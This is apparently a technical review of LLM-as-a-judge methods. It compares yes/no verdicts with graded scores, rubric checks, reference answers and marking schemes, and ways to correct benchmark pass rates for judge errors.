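Llama beat GPT-4o on acceptability but had a lower average score, because it wrote more of both perfect and poor revisions. GPT-4.1 ranked below a 3-billion-parameter model on the yes/no verdict but above it on the grades. The share of acceptable revisions is close to the share that scored 4, so the judge evidently accepted only nearly perfect revisions. If it had also accepted revisions that scored 3 ("largely equivalent"), GPT-4o would have beaten Llama on acceptability. Both rankings are valid. Llama is the better choice if staff must rewrite anything short of a full match, and GPT-4o is better if they can easily repair a near miss.

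### What a threshold discards

Suppose the quality of a set of answers follows a bell curve, and the better half pass. *Dichot Not* calculates that the passing answers average 0.80 standard deviations above the overall mean, and the failing ones 0.80 below it. A pass/fail verdict in effect replaces every score with one of these two averages. The verdicts correlate with the original scores at √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the correlation with human ratings falls by the same factor. If the graded scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.70, the verdicts would correlate with them at 0.56.

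The share of variance explained falls by the square of that factor, to 2/π (64%) of its original value. Comparing two models' averages with pass/fail verdicts therefore takes π/2 = 1.57 times as many answers. If the models differ in average quality by a fifth of a standard deviation, we need about 390 answers from each model with graded scores, or about 620 with pass/fail verdicts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

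The psychologist Jacob Cohen found in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) that splitting one of two variables at the mean reduces statistical power as much as discarding 38% of the cases, and splitting both reduces it as much as discarding 60%. Both variables are split when the judge and the human raters all give yes/no verdicts.

The loss grows as the threshold moves away from the middle. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* gives a general formula, in which p is the share of answers that pass and h is the height of the bell curve at the threshold:

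factor = h / √(p(1 − p))

| Share that passes | Factor | A correlation of 0.70 becomes | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.6 times as many |
| 80% or 20% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 2.0 times |
| 90% or 10% | 0.58 | 0.41 | 2.9 times |
| 95% or 5% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 4.5 times |

A yes/no verdict loses the most information on a test that nearly every answer passes or nearly every answer fails. When about half the answers pass, most of the loss comes from going from three levels to two. With well-placed boundaries, three levels keep a correlation of 0.90 with the original score, and five keep 0.96. Similarly, Godfrey and colleagues found that the largest gain in ranking documents came from using more than two levels.

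### When the finer grades are mostly noise

Husain's FAQ makes the opposite claim, that 1-to-5 ratings need more data to detect a difference. Both claims can be true, because the calculation above assumes that differences among the grades on each side of the threshold reflect differences in quality, which may not hold for a question with one right answer.

A judge might score wrong answers anywhere from 0 to 50 and right answers anywhere from 50 to 100, with every score in each range equally likely. It would always separate right from wrong, but the difference between a 60 and a 90 would be random. Its scores would correlate with correctness at 0.87. Converting them to yes/no verdicts at a cutoff of 50 would raise the correlation to 1, because it would remove only noise.

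Ordinary random error doesn't have this effect. If the scale measures real differences and the judge's errors are the same size throughout it, the yes/no verdicts contain those errors too and lose another 20% of the correlation.

A judge might also assess an answer better when asked a yes/no question than when asked for a grade, if "Does the answer give the correct year?" is clearer than "How accurate is the answer?" But the improvement would have to be large. To match graded scores that correlate with quality at 0.70, the assessment behind the verdict would have to correlate with quality at about 0.88, since 0.88 × 0.80 is 0.70.

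### Direct comparisons

Few studies have collected both yes/no verdicts and graded scores from a judge on the same answers and compared each with human ratings. Two such studies reached opposite conclusions, and neither used a measure fair to both formats.

In *RECITE*, ten experts rated 160 revisions, which gave 200 pairs of ratings to compare with GPT-4o's. On the 0–4 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.694, within the range for pairs of experts (0.531 to 0.823). On the yes/no verdict, plain kappa was 0.292. Ro and Abbasi-Asl therefore made the graded score their main result.

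Quadratic weighting gives nearly full credit for a miss of one level, while a yes/no verdict gives no partial credit. If the judge's and experts' assessments followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.694, splitting both at the median would give a kappa of 0.49. If both accepted only a fifth of the revisions, kappa would be about 0.45. Converting the scores to yes/no verdicts would therefore account for roughly half of the fall to 0.292. The judge and the experts may also have had different ideas of what was acceptable, and the yes/no figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.286.

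*ResearchRubrics* (2025) favors binary verdicts. It grades long reports by AI research agents against lists of criteria, and compares the verdicts of three judges (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with those of human annotators. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when the judge could also award partial credit. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart.

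Part of this gap also comes from the number of verdicts. Random guessing among equally common verdicts gives a macro F1 of 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. As a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the averages are 46% for two verdicts and 32% for three, so the gap is smaller but still real. Macro F1 also gives the partial verdict the same weight as the other two, however rare it is. If the judges scored 0.70 on "met" and on "not met" but only 0.25 on "partly met", the average would be 0.55. That would show that judges and people disagree about partial credit, not that allowing it makes the other verdicts worse. The figure also doesn't test whether the graded version separates good reports from bad ones.

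### Recovering a ranking from an imperfect judge

Yes/no verdicts have a theoretical advantage when nobody has checked the answers. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, asked when a judge's scores alone are enough to put models in the right order, even with unlimited data. With two levels they are, under two assumptions about the judge:

- It treats every model alike. For answers that deserve a given score, its chance of giving each possible score is the same whichever model wrote them.
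- It is less likely to give the lowest score to a good answer than to a bad one.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, though we don't know either figure. A model that answers a share a of the questions correctly then has a pass rate of

0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.6a

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right 50% of the time passes 60% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time passes 66%. Other acceptance rates would change the pass rates but not the models' ranking, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Estimating the models' true accuracies from their pass rates requires a separate correction.

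With three levels, even the ranking of the models can be lost. In the next example, each model has answered 100 questions, and a judge gives 0 points for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly right one and 2 for a right one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores of 0, 1 and 2 | 10, 80, 10 | 40, 30, 30 |
| Average if the judge is always right | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| True scores if the judge gives half of the right answers only 1 point | 10, 70, 20 | 40, 0, 60 |
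| Average in that case | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Model A is better if the judge is accurate, and Model B is better if the judge is too strict about giving full marks. The judge treats both models alike in either case, and its scores fit both explanations equally well. Testing on more questions wouldn't show which model is better, because we still wouldn't know whether the judge is too strict.

Vossler and colleagues explain the difference with geometry. With two levels, each model is a point on a line, and the judge's scoring tendencies set the ends of the line. Moving the ends doesn't change the order of the points. With three levels, each model is a point inside a triangle whose corners we don't know, and moving the corners can change which point represents the higher average score.

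Graded rankings can still be reliable despite this result. If two models' score distributions are very different, no plausible judge would reverse their order, and scoring many models narrows the range of plausible judges. On MT-Bench, where judges used five levels, ranking five models by their plain average scores gave a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking.

The assumption that the judge treats every model alike is also strong. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of each model's correct answers, but accepts 30% of Model A's wrong answers and 45% of Model B's because B writes more persuasively. If A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, A's pass rate is 66% and B's is 67.5%, so the less accurate model scores higher. A weaker version of the theorem allows judges to favor their own answers, but it needs at least two judges and four models.

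Counting partly right answers as wrong can also break the assumption. A judge will probably accept a nearly right answer more often than a badly wrong one. If so, a model with many near misses gets more undeserved passes than one whose errors are large. The theorem therefore supports yes/no judging where answers are either right or wrong, but gives less support for it where quality comes in degrees.

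Vossler and colleagues address this by estimating the judge's habits along with the ranking. Their method starts from a range of plausible judges and gives each model a range of possible ranks. It ranked 19 models on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using verdicts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Its correlation with the true ranking was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for plain averages. On MMLU Pro, another set of multiple-choice questions, the same version did slightly worse than averaging (0.822 against 0.834), although the paper reports better correlations than averaging on every dataset.

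The uncertainty ranges improved more. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems where the judges graded answers as wrong, partly right or right, ordinary 95% ranges contained a model's true rank only 54% of the time. This rose to 90% when the method assumed that a judge might treat models quite differently.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Husain wants raters to make a decision, but a forced choice does not record any other label they would have accepted. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* shows that omitting those labels can lead developers to choose a worse judge.

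Suppose people and two judges label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Seventy are clear cases, and 30 could reasonably get either label. When people must choose, they call those 30 "not toxic". Judge A labels every clear case correctly and identifies the other 30 as ambiguous but calls them "toxic", so it agrees with people on 70 comments. Judge B calls the 30 "not toxic" but gets ten of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees with people on 90. Judge B looks much better by agreement, even though it made ten real errors and Judge A made none.

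The proposed alternative is to ask people and judges for every label they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't replace this information unless raters could also choose "both". If 60% of raters say "not toxic", 60% may be sure the comment is harmless, or everyone may find both labels reasonable and 60% happened to pick that one. Website moderators who remove anything people could reasonably call toxic need to know which is true.

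Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller labels. In one toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge by the fuller labels, but forced choices ranked it second to last and put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

But those fuller labels were partly simulated. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed different rates at which a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They took the range of rates from the LLM judges, which they could prompt both for a forced choice and for every acceptable label. The experiment shows how badly forced choices can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

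The simplest fix is a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it only when both labels are reasonable. This option has one meaning, unlike the middle score that Husain warns against, where a 3 out of 5 can mean "average", "mixed" or "I can't decide". Another fix is a rule such as "answer yes if any reasonable reading is toxic". It keeps the verdict binary and makes everyone settle doubtful cases the same way, but it doesn't record which cases were doubtful. In the experiments, about 100 items labeled both ways were enough to correct most of the distortion in existing forced-choice labels. Graded scales with a few fixed levels have the same problem, since a rater may find both a 3 and a 4 reasonable.

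### Grades built from yes/no checks

A graded score can also be the sum of many yes/no verdicts. Husain suggests this for tracking gradual progress, for example by checking separately for each of five expected facts and reporting that an answer contains four. The checks below are for instructions on changing a flat tire. The four that matter most for safety are worth three points each.

| Check | Weight | Answer X | Answer Y |
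|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on firm, level ground | 3 | yes | yes |
| Apply the parking brake | 3 | no | yes |
| Loosen the nuts before raising the car | 1 | yes | no |
| Put the jack under a jacking point | 3 | no | yes |
| Raise the car until the tire clears the ground | 1 | yes | no |
| Take off the nuts and the flat wheel | 1 | yes | yes |
| Fit the spare and tighten the nuts by hand | 1 | yes | yes |
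| Lower the car | 1 | yes | yes |
| Tighten the nuts fully once the car is down | 3 | yes | yes |
| Check the pressure of the spare | 1 | yes | no |

With equal weights, X scores 8 out of 10 and Y scores 7. With the weights shown, X gets 12 of 18 points (67%) and Y gets 15 (83%). Both would have failed a single yes/no check on whether the instructions were complete. The separate checks record partial success and show where each answer went wrong, but the ranking depends on weights that somebody had to choose.

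The checks also miss any error the list doesn't cover, such as telling the reader to crawl under the raised car. Adding up the checks also lets minor points make up for a dangerous omission, so some checks may work better as requirements that an answer must meet to get any points.

In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) describe how experts at Meta wrote such checks for a current benchmark. Of its 820 problems, 528 have a list of criteria, with a median of six. Each criterion covers one point, overlaps with no other, and contains the information the judge needs to assess it. For example, the criterion "Calculates the length of side AB" also states that the answer is 12 meters, so the judge doesn't have to work out the length. The experts rewrote criteria that often left judges unsure. Each problem took about 11 hours of work in total.

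The scoring in *GIM* departs from plain yes/no checks. For each criterion the judge gives a score s between 0 and 1 and its confidence c in that score, and the result for n criteria is

(s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ) / n

Patel and colleagues call this a confidence-weighted average, but a true weighted average would divide by the sum of the confidences. Dividing by n lowers the score whenever the judge is unsure. A criterion judged fully met with a confidence of 0.6 counts the same as one judged 60% met with a confidence of 1.

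Five judges' scores on the benchmark correlated with one another at 0.92 on average, but their leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. Breaking a grade into checks evidently doesn't make all judges equally strict.

LLM judges agree only moderately with people on single checks. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, grades chatbot replies to health questions with checks written by doctors. *ResearchRubrics* cites a macro F1 of 0.709 for HealthBench's judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested newer models on 406 HealthBench checks. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the majority of the human raters on 70.4% of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 79.6%. On chemistry answers, the three judges agreed with teaching assistants' marks on 76% to 79% of checks. All three are their makers' faster and cheaper models, and some of the disagreement must come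 from checks on which the doctors were divided.

Errors on single checks partly cancel in the total. If an answer meets five of ten checks and a judge gets each check wrong 24% of the time, independently of the others, the total is right on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.35 checks. Errors in one direction don't cancel, so a judge that accepts every met check and 40% of the unmet ones would give this answer an average of 7 instead of 5.

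### One check at a time or the whole list

A judge can receive each check in a separate request or the whole list at once. The usual argument for separate requests is that they avoid the halo effect, in which an examiner who is impressed by an essay's vocabulary also marks its grammar too high. A judge that has just approved four checks may be more likely to approve the fifth. But separate requests don't eliminate the halo effect, because each one still includes the whole answer, and the judge's general impression of it can affect every verdict.

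In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three LLM judges both ways on nine sets of human ratings, for 27 comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly in four. Another 16 were precise enough to rule out a difference of five points or more, and the other seven were inconclusive. All six comparisons on the two sets that consist entirely of yes/no checks, HealthBench and the chemistry answers, were among the 16, and accuracy in them changed by between −0.9 and +2.2 points when the judge saw the whole list.

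The significant differences were in both directions. Seeing the whole list raised accuracy by about six points for Luna and Gemini on essays by English learners, graded on five levels. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies. Only the gains on the essays remained significant after the researchers corrected for 27 comparisons, and both judges were still wrong on most of the essay ratings. These results give little support to worries about halo effects, at least for lists of up to ten criteria, the longest in the study.

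Judging each check in a separate request took 4.9 times as many requests, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, and it writes a verdict and an explanation for every check whether or not the checks share a request. Providers also charge less for the instructions that each request repeats.

A failed request loses more verdicts when it covers the whole list. Five of DeepSeek's 1,021 whole-list requests failed, which lost 24 verdicts, while nine of its 5,003 separate requests failed, which lost nine.

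## Combining references with graded scores for partial credit

Mathematical proofs and legal essays are often partly right, so a judge has to decide how much credit each one deserves. A reference answer shows what earns full marks, but not how many points to deduct for a missing step. Level descriptions set the scores for weaker answers. A marking scheme does this in more detail by dividing the points among the steps of a particular problem. It is like a list of yes/no checks, but it can also give partial points for a step, cap the total, and specify work that earns no points.

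Prometheus combined a reference answer with level descriptions in 2023, and researchers still adapt the prompt template of its successor, Prometheus 2.

### A worked example

Mathematics olympiads usually grade proofs from 0 to 7. The invented prompt below uses that scale.

> Grade this proof from 0 to 7.
>
> Problem: Prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n.
>
> Reference solution (worth 7 points): n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 2 and by 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, it is divisible by 6.
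>
> Marking scheme:
> - 2 points: Writes n³ − n as a product of three consecutive numbers.
> - 2 points: Proves that the product is even.
> - 2 points: Proves that the product is divisible by 3.
> - 1 point: Combines these two proved results to show divisibility by 6.
> - No credit: Checking particular values of n.
>
> Other methods: The reference is not the only valid solution. Give equivalent steps the same points.
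>
> Candidate's proof: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1). Either n or n + 1 is even, so the product is even. For n = 2, 3, 4 and 5 the product is 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all divisible by 3. So n³ − n is always divisible by 6.
>
> Output format: Give the points for each step, with a reason. Then write "Score:" and a whole number from 0 to 7.

The candidate earns 2 points for the product and 2 for showing that it is even. The four examples don't prove divisibility by 3, so that step and the conclusion that depends on it earn no points, and the total score is 4.

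A judge with only the reference could see that a step is missing but not how many points to deduct. One judge might deduct a single point for a small gap, while another might award 2 points because the proof is invalid. A judge with only the marking scheme would know the deduction but would have to work out for itself whether each step is sound. Checking the steps is easy here, but on an olympiad problem it can be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

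The line about other methods protects proofs that don't follow the scheme. For example, a proof by induction can show that going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1), which is always divisible by 6, without factoring n³ − n. A judge that followed the scheme literally would mark this proof down even though it is complete. Research prompts contain similar warnings. One in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script", and one in *QED-Nano* (2026) instructs the judge to treat the reference as one sufficient solution among others.

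### Removing one part at a time

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed the reference answer, the criteria or both from a prompt similar to Prometheus's. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded answers from BiGGen Bench, a set of varied tasks in which each question has human-written criteria, including a description of every score from 1 to 5. Each judge scored every answer five times, and the table gives the correlation between its average score and the human ratings.

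| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Both | 0.666 | 0.641 |

The reference and the criteria each raised the correlation when used alone, and using both raised it most, but their gains overlapped. For GPT-4o, the reference alone added 0.10, the criteria alone 0.15, and both together 0.18. For Llama, both together added 0.30, less than the 0.44 sum of the separate gains. Once the prompt contained the criteria, the reference added only 0.03 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Llama.

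The criteria mattered more than the reference for both judges, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the level descriptions. For the prompts without criteria, Yamauchi and colleagues used the MT-Bench wording, which covers general qualities such as helpfulness and creativity. Those prompts therefore left out both the question's own criterion and the five level descriptions.

In a second test that kept the criterion, describing only scores 1 and 5 worked as well as describing all five, or slightly better. A judge can probably infer what lies between a poor chatbot answer and an excellent one. It is less likely to infer how many marks a proof should lose for a missing step, so this result may not apply to marking schemes.

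Averaging made up for a missing reference in this experiment. GPT-4o's average of five scores without a reference correlated with the human ratings at 0.638, about the same as a single greedy score with both parts in the prompt (0.635). Repeatability was little indication of whether the parts were missing, since GPT-4o's alpha across repeated scores was 0.908 with both and 0.896 with neither.

### Proofs graded from 0 to 7

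Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, using 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solution. Five experts graded the proofs with these schemes, giving credit for valid alternative methods. The table shows the mean absolute error of six judges, in points on the 0–7 scale.

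| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The scheme reduced the error much more than the reference did. Adding the reference to the scheme helped only o3, and most of the resulting changes are within the margin of error.

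Adding the reference to the scheme raised all six judges' average scores by 0.3 to 0.8 points. With the scheme alone, o3's average was 0.38 points below the experts', and with the reference added it matched theirs almost exactly. GPT-5's average went from slightly too low to slightly too high, and the other four judges' averages had already been too high. The reference had no consistent effect on how well the judges ranked the proofs for each problem. Kendall's tau rose for three judges and fell for three.

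Strictness also seems to explain why instructions to follow the scheme to the letter reduced the error for Gemini and o4-mini but increased it for o3. Ma and colleagues suggest that weaker judges need firmer guidance. But the strict wording lowered all three judges' scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which reduces the error of a generous judge but increases it for one whose average was already right. The wording also made all three slightly worse at ranking the proofs.

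Without the reference and the scheme, o3 had trouble judging how close a proof was to complete. It overscored weak proofs, which the experts had scored from 0 to 2, by an average of 1.7 points. It also scored strong proofs 0.8 points lower than it did when given the reference and the scheme. Its scores therefore shifted toward the middle of the scale, where partial credit is hardest to interpret.

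Two features of the experiment favor the marking scheme. The scheme came from the reference solution and repeats its main steps, so a judge given only the scheme still saw much of the reference. The experts had also graded with the same scheme. o3 agreed with the experts less when Ma and colleagues gave it a newly generated scheme for each problem, so part of the gain must come from sharing the experts' rules, not from understanding the proofs better.

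Graded scores were also useful for choosing between proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different judges to pick the best. When o3 judged proofs only as correct or incorrect, its picks averaged 2.48 points, compared with 4.14 for their best grader and 4.62 for always picking the best proof. The finer scale may not explain the whole difference, since the best grader also took the median of five runs.

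Newer judges still make large errors when the prompt includes both a reference solution and a marking scheme. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took reference solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. Fourteen judges graded the resulting 48 proofs. Their agreement with the experts, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was on average only 0.06 higher with a reference and marking scheme than with neither. The best judge reached 0.53 with neither, and none reached 0.70 with both. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76.

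Some small judges, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 8B, did worse with the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up instead. Among larger judges given both parts, Gemini 3 Pro scored proofs 1.35 points too high on average, and Kimi K2.5 more than 2 points too high. These proofs may be especially deceptive because each is a correct solution with a few damaged steps, so it closely resembles the reference.

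Careless wording in a marking scheme can also mislead a capable judge. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade proofs from the 2026 olympiad. It reports that small phrasing faults in the schemes often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human grades.

### Whether the two parts add up

References and written criteria each help a judge when the other is missing, but add less when the other is already there. On BiGGen Bench, the two judges still did best with a reference and criteria together. On proofs, five of six judges did no better with a reference and a marking scheme than with the marking scheme alone.

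The difference probably depends on how much of the solution the criteria contain. A reference adds little to a detailed marking scheme, which already lists the key steps. It should add more to a level description such as "the argument has a minor gap", which contains no details of the solution. If a developer can supply only a reference or a marking scheme for grading proofs, the marking scheme is the better choice.

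The evidence is too limited to conclude more than this. The two experiments that separated the parts used judges from 2025 or earlier. Ospanov and colleagues tested newer judges but removed both parts together. It is also unclear how well a scheme would work if its author had never seen the reference, or whether the same pattern holds for legal essays.

### How the order and names of the levels shift grades

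How a prompt presents its score levels can change the grades even when the criteria stay the same. Li, Dou and colleagues became interested in this while testing a financial advice assistant, when adding one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025).

The experiment started with a prompt that listed the score levels from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer, then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how many of 2,780 BiGGen Bench answers received a different score after each change.

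| Judge | Levels listed from 5 to 1 | Letters E to A | Roman numerals | 5-point reference added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.2% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

Most of the changes were one point. Some would probably have occurred if the judge had graded the same prompt twice, even at a temperature of 0, but the study doesn't report how many.

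Changing the order or names of the levels barely affected overall agreement with people. GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores was 0.615 with the original prompt, 0.623 with the levels reversed and 0.606 with letters as level names. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats such as descending order, but differences this small are a weak reason to do so. It is better to use one layout throughout, because scores for individual answers are not comparable across layouts.

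The score attached to a reference mattered more. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write references that deserved 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, then put them one at a time into the judges' prompt. DeepSeek V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the answers they were grading the same score as the reference. A 5-point reference didn't cause this distortion, and with one in the prompt, the judges' agreement with people was at or near its highest. Adding the 5-point reference changed many grades, mostly for the better.

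*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares choosing a score from a list to answering a multiple-choice question, and finds that six judges favored scores in certain positions, which differed from judge to judge. The paper's remedy is to grade each answer several times, with every score appearing equally often in every position, and combine the results.

### When the marking rules leave a gap

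A reference can show that something is missing from an answer without determining how many points to deduct. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, for example, three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions from 0 to 10. All of them had the official answer and the official grading rules, which base the score on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is.

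In three answers about a company director's authority, the candidates reached the right conclusion but never cited Section 1023/1, the exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. The official answer treats that provision as decisive.

| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
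| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns 0–1 points with unusable reasoning and 7–8 with good reasoning. The rules don't specify which range applies when an answer omits the decisive provision. The three judges in the table all named Section 1023/1 in their explanations, so they noticed the omission and disagreed with Examiner A only about how many points to deduct for it.

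Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 points on these answers. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near Examiner A, with an average of 2.3, and it gave one of the three answers 5.5. A benchmark that chooses its judge by agreement with the average examiner would therefore adopt the majority's reading without anyone having decided that it is right. Leaving out these three answers raised agreement among the examiners from an alpha of 0.36 to 0.73, close to the 0.79 among the three judges in the table. A rule about missing provisions might have removed most of the dispute.

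The study also withheld each part of the prompt from those three judges. Their agreement with one another fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading rules and to 0.47 without the official answer. Unlike the experiments on proofs, this suggests the reference matters more than the grading rules. But these figures measure the judges' agreement with one another, not with the examiners, and they are very uncertain because they come from only 15 answers.

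### Checking a scale with control answers

Developers can test a grading scale with control answers, whose correct scores they already know. *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 81 German public-law cases. Models write a full legal opinion on each case, and three judges compare it with a reference solution, which is about 7,000 words long on average. Each judge gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the benchmark reports the median multiplied by 100.

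The researchers submitted three controls for each of the 81 cases. The case's own reference solution scored 100 every time. A reference solution to a different case scored 0, which shows that writing in an expert legal style isn't enough to earn points. An answer that only repeated the facts of the case also scored 0.

As Al Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge, these are easy tests for a judge that has the reference, and they check only the ends of the scale. The 32 models they evaluated scored between 5 and 76, and the judges agreed less in that range. For example, one judge gave Claude Opus 5's opinions an average of 70, another gave them 74 and the third gave them 90. The judges ranked the models almost identically, so they differed mainly in severity.

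Claude Opus 5 also graded 21 of the opinions as an outside check. It ranked them much as the three judges did, but its scores rose by only 0.56 points on average for each extra point the judges gave. It was stricter about invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions. No lawyer has graded the opinions, so it is unclear whose level of strictness is right.

Checking the middle of a scale requires control answers that deserve partial credit. The damaged proofs of Ospanov and colleagues are an example, because each contains errors with a planned point deduction. A similar control for the divisibility problem is the reference solution with the claim about a multiple of 3 deleted. This version loses the 2 points for that step and the 1 point for the conclusion, so a judge that applies the scheme correctly should give it 4 points instead of 7.

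## What judge errors do to benchmark results, and how to check a design

Many benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of a model's answers that the judge accepts. This rate depends on the judge's errors as well as on the model. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a share θ of the model's answers is correct, then

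observed pass rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ

A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20 would give a model that is right 60% of the time a pass rate of 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 65%. A model that is right 70% of the time would get 72.5%. The gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 7.5 because it is multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.75 here. TPR − FPR equals 2 × the judge's balanced accuracy − 1.

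A good reference answer might lower the FPR to 0.05. The table's last column shows how many answers we would need from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, if the models answered separate sets of questions.

| Judge | 60% model | 70% model | Gap | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 350 |
| TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05 | 59% | 68% | 9 points | 450 |
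| TPR 0.95, FPR 0.20 | 65% | 72.5% | 7.5 points | 600 |

The judge with an FPR of 0.20 overrates every model whose true accuracy is below 80% and underrates every model whose true accuracy is above 80%. At 80%, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out.

### Correcting the pass rate

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

θ = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second model, the formula gives (0.725 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.70, which is its true accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the TPR and FPR from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the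 judge have graded.

A small sample makes the correction imprecise. With 50 correct and 50 wrong answers in the sample, the corrected accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about ±7 points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers. With an FPR of 0.05, the margin would be ±5 points.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels make the full interval less than 10 points wide. But the observed pass rate and the FPR are both 30% in that example, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval can only extend upward. The same judge would need about 640 labels for a model that is right half the time.

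People could instead grade the model's answers directly. Lee and colleagues work out when calibration is a better use of their labels. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, that accuracy has to exceed about 85%. At 90%, calibration is better for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

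The correction removed most of the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's win rates for six models on Chatbot Arena. But the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could distinguish only models whose win rates were far apart.

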